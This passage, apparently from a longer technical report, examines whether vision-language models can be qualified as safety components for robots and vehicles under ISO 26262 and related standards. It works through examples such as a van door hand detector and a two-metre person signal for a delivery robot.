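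Contact with furniture and walls was the hardest for the models to recognise. On average they identified 21% of these clips, compared with 39% of clips in which the robot touched a person. The premise that chatbot use is relevant to a robot looks weakest here, because a chatbot user has little reason to ask whether the body carrying the camera is touching a table. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained further for robotics, raised fewer false alarms than the other two models but didn't score better overall.

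Wang and colleagues repeated the test for GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people. The model was right about the current situation in 52% of 50 clips, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24). A function that stops a machine needs accurate distance estimates, while rough ones are enough for most captions.

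Scores like these go out of date quickly, and a future model may do well on all three tests. The tests would then give a robot maker good evidence. The number of people who had used the model as a chatbot would add little, since some of the models that failed were already popular.

### Dependencies that ordinary use conceals

The software that stopped when assessors jammed a GPS signal had probably worked well until then because the signal was nearly always available. Vision-language models can similarly depend on regularities in ordinary pictures.

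*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes a test with 355 pairs of construction-site pictures. Each pair had one picture of a worker near an excavator and one of a worker outside the machine's operating zone. Qwen2.5-VL reported a hazard in 300 of the near pictures but judged only 92 of the far ones safe. InternVL3.5 reported a hazard in all 710 pictures. According to the paper's title, the models rely on which objects appear together and neglect the distance between them. That shortcut may often give the right answer in everyday photographs, so ordinary use would do little to expose it.

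Qwen2.5-VL raised far too many alarms on the construction pictures, but a model of the same family missed nearly all the unsafe frames in the tests by Farooq and colleagues. An engineer therefore can't say that the model generally raises too many alarms or too few, or correct for a known bias when using it for a new task.

Movement may also matter, because chatbot users mostly send single pictures, while a robot has to know whether a hand is moving towards a blade. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models used as driving assistants can work out what will happen next. Small changes to the input often changed the answers, sometimes until they were close to random guessing. The models that understood pictures best weren't always the best at reasoning about time, so even a very good record with still pictures leaves that ability largely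 untested.

### Where chatbot use may overlap with a robot's

Chatbot use can still be relevant to some robots, because people photograph kitchens, tools and appliances. If 1% of the 600 million images a year in the earlier estimate showed a household scene, that would be 6 million pictures a year, taken in more homes than any robot maker could visit. They could at least show which common objects a model tends to misidentify.

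Smart glasses with a built-in assistant come closer still, because someone who wears them while cooking supplies pictures of hands moving near knives, taken from above and without careful framing. But the camera is on a person's head rather than a robot's arm, and the wearer is more likely to ask about the recipe than about the knife. The real recordings on which GPT-5.5 did no better than guessing also came from a head-worn camera, so such pictures aren't necessarily easy for a popular model.

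A narrow function has a better chance if it resembles what people already ask. Most questions in *VisionArena* involve reading text, so a robot that reads a container's label before putting it on a hot stove might be a good candidate. Suppose one past picture in 1,000 showed such a label and the robot's model only reads these labels. A billion failure-free demands would then include a million labels and bound the failure probability at 3 in a million per label. A robot that read three labels an hour would be just within SIL 1. This calculation is generous, because no real model has a failure-free record of that length. People also hold a label up to the camera to make it legible, whereas a robot may see it sideways and half covered by its own gripper.

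Chatbot use may also be relevant to judging how bad a collision would be. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour showed models 100 pictures of an object or substance about to collide with a robot and asked them to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10. The ratings varied between models but were plausible across eight categories of object. This task draws on general knowledge that chatbot users also rely on, such as the fact that a vase breaks more easily than a cushion. It requires much less precision about distance than detecting a hand near a blade, and a second system could measure the distance.

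### Evidence that would establish overlap

A robot maker who wanted to use a chatbot's record would first have to find out what the robot's cameras see. Several weeks of supervised operation would show how often each class of picture occurs. The rare classes need the most care, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out. If engineers estimate that a class makes up one demand in a million when it may be one in 10,000, the true bound could be about 100 times higher than the one they claim.

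The provider would then count the same classes in its logs. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) shows that researchers can study images uploaded to chatbots on a useful scale without exposing the users. It covers 42,617 Microsoft Copilot and 23,413 ChatGPT conversations that included an uploaded image. Automated systems removed personal details and wrote a short summary of each conversation, so the researchers didn't need the original images. But a summary of what the user wanted would rarely mention a hand at the edge of the picture. To support a safety claim, the provider would have to classify the original images.

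The robot also needs some protection against classes that neither company listed. Hodge and colleagues review detectors that flag inputs unlike those a model has learned from, and the robot could stop whenever a detector flagged one. These detectors would miss some problems because, as Hodge and colleagues note, a model can also have gaps in the kinds of input it was trained to handle. For example, it may fail to learn a particular traffic sign because of how its developers trained it.

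The robot maker would find it hardest to show that the model fails equally often within each class in both settings. An engineer could take pictures of gloved hands from the chatbot's logs and the robot's video, ask the model the robot's question about each one, and compare the error rates. A few thousand pictures would reveal a large difference. But the bread slicer, with ten approaches an hour, needs a failure probability below one in a million per approach. Confirming that the error rates match at that level would take millions of pictures from the robot, which could support the claim without the chatbot's record.

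## Qualifying a vision-language model as an existing software component

Clause 12 of ISO 26262-8:2018 also lets a manufacturer qualify an existing software component by testing it against a specification instead of relying on its operating history, so in principle a model released last week could qualify.

Suppose a van maker fits a camera above a powered sliding door. The software sends each image to a small vision-language model to check whether a hand is in the gap, and the door stops unless the model outputs "no". ISO 26262 applies directly to the door because it is part of a vehicle.

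### What clause 12 requires

Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues (2014), in *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW*, go through the clause item by item for SAFE, a European research project on vehicle software. They used the 2011 edition. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* shows that the 2018 edition keeps the procedure and divides it into specifying the qualification and verifying it. According to Lisner and colleagues, a component qualifies if the manufacturer has:

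- a specification of the component
- evidence that the component meets its requirements
- evidence that it suits the intended use
- evidence that its developers followed an appropriate national or international standard

The documentation has to describe the component's requirements, configuration, interfaces and dependencies on other software. It also has to explain how to integrate the component and how it reacts to abnormal operating conditions, and list known anomalies with a workaround for each. The tests must cover the requirements in both normal operation and failure. For ASIL D, the manufacturer also has to check that the tests exercise enough of the code. These results hold only while the implementation stays unchanged.

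The van maker can easily provide some of this. The configuration is a particular set of weights, a numerical precision and a fixed question. The interface takes one picture and returns "yes" or "no". Mud on the lens is an abnormal condition. The model would still answer, but a simple check for dark or blurred pictures could stop the door first.

Known anomalies are harder to handle. A conventional program might fail when a file name is longer than 255 characters, and the workaround is to use shorter names. If the model misses the hand in 100 of 10,000 test pictures, the van maker has 100 known anomalies but can't write workarounds for them, because nobody can say exactly what triggers them.

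The tests must also not reveal any error that would violate a safety requirement. If the requirement is to stop for a hand, each of the 100 misses is such an error. The van maker could train the model further on the pictures it got wrong, but that would change the implementation. The changed model would need testing again on new pictures, because it would have been trained on the old ones.

The last of the four criteria means that clause 12 doesn't rely on tests alone. A van maker who downloads an open model needs its developer to show that the development followed a recognised standard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that such requirements exist because nobody can test software exhaustively.

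### Software from outside the car industry

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), known as PAS 8926, covers software that was not developed to ISO 26262, such as a general-purpose operating system. Its first step is for the integrator to rate the software's provenance and complexity.

For provenance, P1 means there is evidence of a development process based on a suitable standard, which may be a general software standard or another safety standard such as IEC 61508. P2 means the process has gaps, but they are acceptable or manageable. P3 covers everything else. For complexity, C1 means that none of the chosen measures is high. C2 means that some are high but the resulting risk is low or manageable, and C3 again covers everything else. The two ratings together determine the class:

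| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| **C2** | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| **C3** | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes straight to qualification under clause 12, while Class II software needs additional safety work planned for the particular case. Good evidence can move a P1, C2 component into Class I, and gaps that need extra safety work move a P2, C1 component into Class II.

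The integrator also carries out an impact analysis for a specific version and configuration, covering the ASIL, interfaces, timing, configuration data and existing documents. The integrator must show that functions the vehicle doesn't use cannot interfere with safety, and that any unintended behaviour is absent or low-risk. Class II software then undergoes a suitability evaluation. If there isn't enough design information, engineers analyse the design retrospectively and identify its parts. They then verify the software in its new use.

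The *Component Classification Guideline* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, applies a similar scheme with numerical thresholds. A component written in the Rust language has low complexity if it has under 1,000 lines, fewer than five public functions and tests that cover more than 90% of its code. A component well above 1,000 lines is too complex to manage, so engineers keep dividing it into smaller components and rating each one until all are simple enough.

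### The program and the weights

The van's model consists of a program and a file of weights. The program loads a picture, performs a fixed series of calculations and returns an answer. A program that runs only one model may need just a few thousand lines of code, although it usually calls much larger libraries for the graphics processor.

Engineers can specify exactly what numbers this program must produce for a given picture and set of weights, within a stated rounding error, and can compare its results with those of a slower reference program. This testing matters because a program that accidentally swaps red and blue may still give plausible answers while missing more hands. The code also divides naturally into parts, such as loading the picture and multiplying matrices. With good records it could reach P2 and C1 or C2, so qualification looks achievable, although the graphics libraries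 would take a lot of work.

None of this shows that the weights are right, because the program would pass the same tests even with weights that never recognise a hand.

The usual complexity measures don't capture the weights either. The program has the same number of lines and branches whether it uses 4 million weights or 4 billion. An integrator who measured only the code could therefore give a very large model the lowest complexity rating. ISO/PAS 8926 guards against this by requiring a rationale for the chosen measures and by defining complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify. By that definition, the weights of a vision-language model are extremely complex.

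A rating of C3 therefore seems right for the weights of a general-purpose model. If the developer has published little about how it chose the data and trained the model, the provenance is P3, and PAS 8926 doesn't recommend using the model for functional safety.

The advocate could challenge either rating. A model that answers one question, with a separate sensor to catch its failures, might count as complex but manageable, which would make it C2 and put it in Class II. This argument is reasonable because PAS 8926 allows for external safety mechanisms, but much of the safety would then come from the sensor. Alternatively, a developer that had documented its data collection and training under a recognised standard might claim P2, and even a C3 model would then be in Class II. This second argument is probably more useful, because providers could start keeping such records for future models.

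Under Class II, identifying the model's parts is still a problem. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that any specialisation within a network emerges during training and is unstable, since it can change arbitrarily if the network is retrained on slightly different data. They regard the layers as a generic means of executing what the model has learned. An engineer can list the layers, but no single layer has the specific function of recognising thumbs.

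Unused functions are also hard to exclude. The van doesn't need the model's ability to read, but a sticker beside the door with the words "no hands in the gap" might influence the model's answer, and the van maker can't switch reading off in a configuration file. PAS 8926 suggests analysing which parts of the software call which others, but a neural network performs nearly the same calculations whether or not a picture contains words. Tests with many stickers would be more informative than this analysis.

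### How much of ISO 26262 fits machine learning

Salay and colleagues examined this question before either of the newer ISO documents existed. They counted 75 software development techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40% of the unit-level techniques could not apply to a learned component. For example, a rule against reusing variable names has no meaning for a set of weights. Others applied unchanged or needed some adaptation.

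Salay and colleagues list boundary value analysis among the techniques that need no change, because it treats a component as a closed box. An engineer can run such tests on a neural network, but a correct answer at a boundary is weak evidence about how the network will handle other inputs. Morikawa and Matsubara rejected these tests for learned components.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treated the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model as separate obstacles. For each obstacle alone, they calculated the share of verification and testing methods that would remain usable. They counted highly recommended methods double and averaged over the four ASILs.

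| Obstacle | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A general-purpose vision-language model presents both obstacles. A method that fails under either obstacle alone presumably also fails under both, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. A good specification would therefore help the van maker mainly with testing.

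Salay and colleagues recommended accepting partial specifications for functions that depend on perception, rather than demanding complete ones or keeping machine learning out of cars. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. For the van door, an engineer could require that shifting the picture by a few pixels never changes the answer, and could test this on any number of pictures without labelling them. But a model that always answered "no" would pass, so such rules can only supplement tests with real hands.

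### What PAS 8800 changes

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as PAS 8800. It treats a trained model as an AI element, so a manufacturer no longer has to present the weights as ordinary code. One annex is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, which addresses the question Salay and Czarnecki had worked through. Another covers how to identify software units within neural networks. Both annexes are informative, so they add no requirements.

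PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough. It is a malfunction if the van's program swaps red and blue, but a functional insufficiency if the model misses a grey glove even though every calculation is correct. ISO excludes nominal performance from the scope of ISO 26262-8, so even a complete qualification under clause 12 could leave the missed glove unaddressed.

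For the missed glove, PAS 8800 relies on an assurance argument specific to each project because, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for anyone to prescribe in detail what process or product would make the remaining risk acceptable. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI element, defines its range of inputs, manages the data sets, tests and analyses the element, and keeps re-evaluating the argument once vehicles are on the road.

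This suits a vision-language model much better than clause 12 does, but it gives the van maker less certainty about what is enough. According to ISO's scope statement, PAS 8800 covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) also points out that PAS 8800 doesn't define how a learned component reaches a particular ASIL.

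CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, has proposed a way to fill that gap. The proposal adds three phases to development: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Developers test the output of each phase for properties such as robustness, and more effective test methods support a higher ASIL. The idea comes from IEC 61508, which grades methods by rigour. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the proposal, but an assessor elsewhere doesn't have to accept it. The rules may also change, because ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

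### One question and a million pictures

The strongest case for qualification would combine a frozen model, one fixed question and a very large test, which together would give far better evidence than any chatbot log. Suppose the van maker collects a million independent pictures of hands in the door gap, from a toddler's to a large adult's, gloved and bare, by day and by night, and the model recognises every hand. By the 3/n rule, the probability of missing a hand is below 3 in a million at 95% confidence, as long as the test pictures represent what the door's camera will see.

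The specification would still be incomplete. It might not cover, for example, a hand wrapped in a bandage or hidden behind a shopping bag. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a specification is valuable because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, unlike a set of examples, which covers only its members. A sample can still support a statistical claim about cases outside it, but that claim concerns an error rate, whereas clause 12 expects a component to meet its requirements without known safety-related errors.

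The van maker could avoid the problem by requiring the door to stop for anything in the gap. That requirement is much easier to specify, but a light beam across the gap can also meet it. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require conventional programming for any function that people can fully specify. A vision-language model is most useful for functions that are hard to specify, such as closing the door on a coat but never on a hand, and those are the functions it is hardest to qualify for.

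Structural coverage doesn't show whether a million pictures are enough. In conventional code, a line that no test has run may contain an undiscovered fault. In the van's program, a single picture runs nearly every line, so coverage is close to 100% after one test. Salay and Czarnecki mention newer measures that count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. These are more relevant, but tests can activate every neuron and still cover few of the possible combinations. A thousand neurons that can each be on or off have about 10^301 combinations, and a million pictures can test at most a million of them.

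A model can also pass for the wrong reason. In most pictures of a hand in the gap, a person is probably standing next to the van. If the pictures of an empty gap rarely show anyone nearby, a model that detects people instead of hands could score almost perfectly, then miss the hand of a child who reaches out from inside the van. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring an analysis of why each test passed or failed. With a million pictures, engineers could check only a sample of the reasons. They could also test whether the model detects hands or people by staging pictures of people beside an empty gap and of small hands reaching out with nobody else in view.

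The van maker can use all this evidence in an assurance argument under PAS 8800, together with a second sensor and monitoring after sale. The argument would apply to one door, one camera position and one version of the model. If next year's van has a lower camera, its maker will have to show that the million pictures still represent what the camera sees, or collect new ones.

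## Developing a vision-language model as a safety element out of context

ISO 26262 also lets a supplier develop a safety-related part before knowing which vehicle will contain it. Such a part is called a safety element out of context (SEooC), and clause 9 of Part 10 describes the procedure. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, gives microcontrollers and communication software as typical examples. Many different vehicles need them, so developing them again for each one would be wasteful.

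An SEooC is assessed on how its supplier developed it, so a part can qualify before anyone has bought it. Even very wide use would not provide any of the documents that the procedure requires. The supplier of a vision-language model would have to produce those documents for a model that began as a general-purpose product.

### The procedure, step by step

The supplier carries out the first four steps and the integrator the last three:

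1. Assume a use, including the likely hazards and what the rest of the vehicle will do.
2. Derive safety requirements from that use and give each one an ASIL.
3. Develop the element to those requirements under ISO 26262 and verify that it meets them.
4. Write a safety manual containing the assumed requirements, the assumptions of use and instructions for integration.
5. Compare the assumed requirements with those of the real vehicle, and check every assumption of use.
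6. If something doesn't match, add a safety measure or choose a different element.
7. Cover the requirements that the element doesn't meet, and test the complete system.

An assumption of use is a condition that the supplier relies on and the integrator has to ensure. For example, a processor's safety manual might require a separate timer that restarts the processor if it hangs. A vehicle maker that leaves out the timer can't rely on the supplier's safety argument, even if the processor is flawless.

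Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, warns that an SEooC's ASIL is only a target until the vehicle maker integrates the element. The supplier can skip activities that need a complete vehicle, but must declare and justify each omission. In Intertek's experience, most integration problems come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures.

The machinery standards that apply to robots don't formally recognise SEooCs, but their certified subsystems are similar. Intertek considers an automotive SEooC a reasonable starting point for a robot if engineers recheck its assumptions, recalculate the safety figures and rewrite the safety case.

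An SEooC often has functions that a particular integrator doesn't need. ZVEI regards this as normal, because the supplier developed those functions to the stated ASIL too, and ISO 26262 lets the integrator deactivate them. A general-purpose model's unneeded functions are a bigger problem, because nobody developed them to an ASIL and, as with the van door's model, the integrator can't switch them off.

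### A signal for "person within two metres"

Suppose a supplier wants to sell a model that detects when a person is within two metres of an indoor delivery robot, so that the robot can stop. The supplier follows the SEooC procedure but aims for SIL 1, because the machinery standards apply to the robot.

The supplier first has to work out whether two metres is enough. In this example, the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the robot stops if the model detects the person in any of the first three pictures taken after the person crosses the two-metre line.

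The third picture arrives at most 0.3 seconds after the person crosses the line, and processing it takes another 0.1 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the gap shrinks by 2.1 × 0.4 = 0.84 metres. Braking takes half a second, during which the robot moves about 0.13 metres and the person 0.8 metres. In total the gap shrinks by about 1.77 metres, which leaves 23 centimetres for errors in judging distance.

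To set the permitted miss rate, the supplier assumes that people come within two metres of the robot ten times an hour. As with the bread slicer, SIL 1 then allows fewer than one miss in a million encounters. The supplier has to state the requirement per encounter rather than per picture, because a model that misses people in 5% of pictures might miss one person in twenty in every picture of them.

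The table lists the main items in a draft safety manual and the evidence the supplier of a general-purpose model could provide for each today.

| Line | Draft content | Evidence available today |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed use | Indoor robot on a level floor, at most 0.5 metres per second | None needed, but the supplier has to justify the assumption |
| Assumed requirement | Signal within 0.4 seconds when any part of a person comes within two metres | None needed, but the supplier has to justify it |
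| Operating conditions | Normal indoor lighting; people standing, sitting, crouching or lying; no mirrors or glass walls | Partial: the supplier can test each condition but may know little about how well the training data cover it |
| Camera and computer | One named camera 60 centimetres above the floor, ten pictures a second, one named computer | Full: the supplier can measure the timing |
| Version | Fixed weights, numerical precision and question | Full: a file hash and a configuration record |
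| Missed people | Fewer than one encounter in a million | None |
| Distance | Error of at most 20 centimetres | None: the supplier could measure the error, but current models would probably fail |
| Needless stops | At most one an hour | Full: a few weeks of trials would be enough |
| Development record | Data chosen for this requirement, and verification by independent staff | None for the original training; the supplier could still arrange the verification |

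The supplier can fill in the lines about equipment and configuration, but not the two that matter most for safety, miss rate and distance. By the 3/n rule, supporting the miss rate would take about 3 million independent encounters without a miss, which the supplier could collect only with a fleet that some other system keeps safe. GPT-5.5's distance estimates correlated only weakly with measured distances in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

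A conventional element's safety manual would not state how often the element misses people. ZVEI writes that software doesn't fail with a certain probability, because a fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't, and any fault that does needs a measure against it. By that rule, each known type of miss would need a measure outside the model. Stating a miss rate is more realistic for a learned component, but the rate holds only for the mix of people, clothes and lighting in the supplier's tests.

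The supplier would also need these assumptions of use:

- The robot keeps to the speed limit and achieves the assumed braking even with its heaviest load.
- The camera stays clean and correctly aligned, and its view covers every direction in which the robot can move.
- The robot stops if a picture is too dark or blurred, or if an answer arrives late.
- Nobody changes the weights, the question or the computer without asking the supplier.

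The integrator could check most of these in a few days. They would measure the stopping distance on the most slippery floor, unplug the camera to confirm that the robot stops, and compare the file hash with the one in the manual. They would also survey the building for glass walls and stage approaches by different people, including someone in a wheelchair. The staged approaches can reveal a camera at the wrong height or a group of people that the supplier overlooked, although a few hundred of them can't confirm a miss rate of one in a million.

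Suppose the integrator's robot travels at 1 metre per second. The same calculation gives 3.14 metres, so the robot could hit someone even if the model worked perfectly. With brakes twice as strong, the robot would still need 2.09 metres. The integrator could limit the robot to 0.5 metres per second, add another sensor that detects people further away, or ask the supplier for a version with a longer range. A longer range would be a new requirement, and the supplier would have to test the model again with people who look smaller in the picture.

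### Whether a finished model can become an SEooC

Under ISO 26262, the assumed requirements determine how the supplier develops the element. If a supplier instead wrote the manual after training, by testing the finished model and listing whatever it did well as its assumed requirements, the tests would still be useful evidence, but the supplier could not claim to have developed the model under ISO 26262.

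*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, shows what the supplier should have done from the start. It works through the development of a stop-sign detector for British roads under ISO/PAS 8800. The safety analysis begins with how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From that figure, the engineers derive a requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames. They also require the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a position error could make the vehicle brake when it shouldn't.

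The data must also meet requirements. Hawkins starts with about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of traffic sign from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, check that the camera is comparable to the vehicle's, and train labellers to mark partly hidden signs. The collection has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. People who took no part in development assemble the verification data and include extra pictures of difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

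The supplier of a general-purpose model can't go back and choose its training data this way. But Hawkins's developers also start their detector with existing weights, taken from an autonomous truck's network, because the two vehicles encounter similar enough scenes for those weights to speed up training. They then train the network on the new data and test it against the new requirements. Earlier use in another product therefore doesn't rule out a network, at least in this example.

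A supplier could apply the same reasoning to an open vision-language model by treating the downloaded weights as a starting point, training the model to give only the two-metre signal, and keeping full records from then on. This seems the most promising way to make an SEooC from a general-purpose model. The analogy with the truck is imperfect, though, because the truck's network had already learned to interpret road scenes, while a general-purpose model has learned from a vast mixture of pictures and text that the supplier probably can't inspect. That mixture might include some of the verification pictures, so the supplier would have to take new ones.

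Alternatively, the supplier could use the large general-purpose model only to label pictures, then train a small detector on the labeled pictures. The large model would become a development tool and never run on the robot, which would also keep its unneeded functions off the robot. People would still have to check the labels, because the detector could learn the large model's mistakes.

Even a supplier who starts correctly has to replace much of the usual software evidence. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who assesses safety systems at the certification company exida, lists seven techniques that don't apply directly to typical AI models, including tracing requirements to the implementation, measuring code coverage and testing individual units. Assessors also have new questions to answer, such as whether there are enough training data and whether they cover the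 whole operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. O'Brien adds that the industry has not yet agreed how to meet ISO/PAS 8800's requirements, such as showing that the AI risk is acceptably low. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same two-metre model.

### What existing certificates cover

Several AI-related products already have ISO 26262 certificates, but most cover the equipment that runs a model. NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for automated vehicles, is an example of an SEooC. According to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, the inspection company TÜV SÜD found that the chip met ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random hardware faults. NVIDIA (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD also certified DriveOS 6.0, the operating software for its vehicle computers, to ASIL D.

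NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for products built on its platform. The American accreditation body ANAB (2025) accredits the laboratory to check products against the chip's safety manual and the safety requirements for integrators. Such inspection is a sensible response to the violated assumptions that Intertek describes, and a supplier of a two-metre model could offer a similar service.

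Neural processors, the circuits that do a network's arithmetic, have certificates too. Flaherty's *First ASIL B certification for neural processor IP* reports one for aiMotive's aiWare4, a design that a chip maker still has to build into a chip. VeriSilicon (2025) announced an ASIL B certificate for another design. Synopsys supplies its safety-related neural processors with safety manuals and failure analyses, which help chip makers with their own assessments.

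The closest case to a certified model comes from Helm.ai, which makes driving software. *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components* describes a system that detects objects and combines several camera views into a map of the surroundings. Components of this system received ASIL B(D) certification after UL Solutions assessed them as software SEooCs. The (D) means that the original requirement was ASIL D and engineers divided it between independent elements, so another element has to provide the rest of the protection.

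| Product | What the certificate or assessment covers | Level | Includes a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Orin | Chip, as an SEooC | ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random ones | No |
| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0 | Operating software | ASIL D | No |
| aiMotive aiWare4 | Neural processor design | ASIL B | No |
| VeriSilicon VIP9000NanoOi-FS | Neural processor design | ASIL B | No |
| Helm.ai Vision | Some components of the perception software, as SEooCs | ASIL B(D) | Not stated |

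Helm.ai's announcement doesn't identify the certified components. They might include the trained networks, or only the conventional code around them, such as the part that checks camera input. A vehicle maker would need the certificate and the safety manual to find out. Even if the networks are included, they come from a company that develops perception software for driving, so the certificate would be weak support for a model that was originally developed as a chatbot.

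The certified chips would still help the supplier of the two-metre model. A chip with a good safety manual reduces the chance that a hardware fault corrupts an answer, and the supplier could name it in the line about the computer. But the chip does not make the model any better at detecting people in wheelchairs.

### Published safety cases for learned components

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. The six stages of AMLAS cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers collect evidence and fit it into a template for that part of the argument.

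Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built for a driving simulator. A radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera picture for a pedestrian, and a second network rejects pictures that look too unlike the training data. The requirements resemble those for the two-metre model:

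- The system misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It locates pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten pictures a second.
- In 99% of sequences of five pictures, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one picture.

SMIRK's requirement on sequences improves on a simple rate per frame because it limits how often misses can cluster. Hawkins's 95% of frames could in principle allow a detector to miss one stop sign in twenty completely. SMIRK's rule still allows 1% of sequences to do worse, which would be far too many for the delivery robot. Its position error of 50 centimetres is also more than twice the robot's 23-centimetre margin.

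Borg and colleagues deliberately chose easy operating conditions. The simulated car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. AMLAS still required 34 items of evidence. The developers trained the detector on three adult figures and reserved a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final verification. This tests well whether the detector recognises unfamiliar people, but three figures represent very little of the variety of people in a hospital corridor. Borg and colleagues also found that using a simulator particularly limits the value of the examples without pedestrians, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

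Even a perfect SMIRK detector would need a new hazard analysis for a robot. In SMIRK's analysis, a driver can usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but cannot counteract needless emergency braking. The delivery robot has no driver on board to compensate for a miss, and a needless stop at 0.5 metres per second is mostly an inconvenience.

Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language. It is the published case closest to a vision-language-action controller. Its main claim, that SimLingo is safe enough to use, holds only in a stated context that includes the CARLA driving simulator and a camera as the sensor. Their two reusable patterns cover rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. An instruction to reverse, for example, may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly when somebody is behind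 the car. They analysed such instructions in nine situations, including overtaking and changing lanes.

The two-metre model avoids these hazards because it is always asked the same question. A complete robot controller that accepts spoken or written instructions can't avoid them, so its supplier would need something like Yu and colleagues' patterns as well as evidence about perception. The patterns are still at an early stage, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions and inconsistent perception for future work.

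### Whether the claim belongs to the model or the system

The SMIRK and stop-sign cases support the view that engineers can treat a narrow perception model as a component by giving it a measurable requirement, defining where it will work, and testing it there. Others doubt that a safety claim about a general-purpose model means anything until someone has chosen a use for it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, write that assuring such models conflicts with established safety practice because their developers rarely specify an intended context. Paterson and colleagues hold that any safety claim depends on the system, its environment and its hazards, and say that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional machine learning rather than generative models.

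These views are more compatible than they appear, and Hawkins has contributed to work on both sides. An SEooC has an assumed context, so its supplier claims only that the model will detect people at the stated rate if the robot and its surroundings match the safety manual. Integrators can check these conditions for their own robots. However, the supplier may have overlooked a relevant condition, such as a mirrored wall in a corridor. This risk is greater for a vision model than for a conventional element because so many features of a scene can affect the model's answer.

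A general-purpose model doesn't have a comparable set of conditions. Habli and colleagues' framework includes a safety argument for general-purpose models, which can support the argument for a model with a specific purpose. But they note that current work on such arguments concentrates on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A robot maker can't use even good evidence about those capabilities to judge whether the model will fail to detect people.

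The developer of a general-purpose model could still make it easier for someone else to build an SEooC. It could document where the training data came from, keep old versions available and publish known weaknesses in recognising people. A specialist company could then train the model for the two-metre signal, collect the verification images and take responsibility for the safety manual. It would have to repeat much of that work for a signal about hands near a blade, even if both products started from the same weights.

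## What field experience can support instead

A robot maker can use a vision-language model that hasn't been shown to be safe enough, as long as the robot's safety doesn't depend on the model. Another function then meets the robot's safety requirement, so the maker doesn't need to use the model's history as a chatbot as evidence of safety.

### Keeping the model out of the safety function

In this design the model chooses the robot's actions, and a separate function, developed conventionally to the standards, limits them. The indoor delivery robot could have a safety-rated laser scanner that stops the wheels whenever anything enters the zone ahead. The scanner can't tell a person from a cardboard box, so the robot will also stop for boxes. Automated cars can have a more elaborate version, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) call doer, checker and fallback in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity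 when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. One channel proposes a path, a checker approves or rejects it, and a simple fallback takes over after a rejection.

The design works only if the safety function is independent of the model. Kim and colleagues ask for a safety layer that engineers can verify separately and that nothing can bypass while the robot is running. For the delivery robot, that would mean:

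- The scanner has its own sensor and processor, and the robot stops if either loses power.
- The scanner's stop signal overrides every command from the model, and the model can't change the scanner's settings.
- The scanner reaches the required SIL alone, even if the model drives straight at somebody at full speed.
- A conventional controller enforces the speed limit that the scanner's stopping distance assumes.

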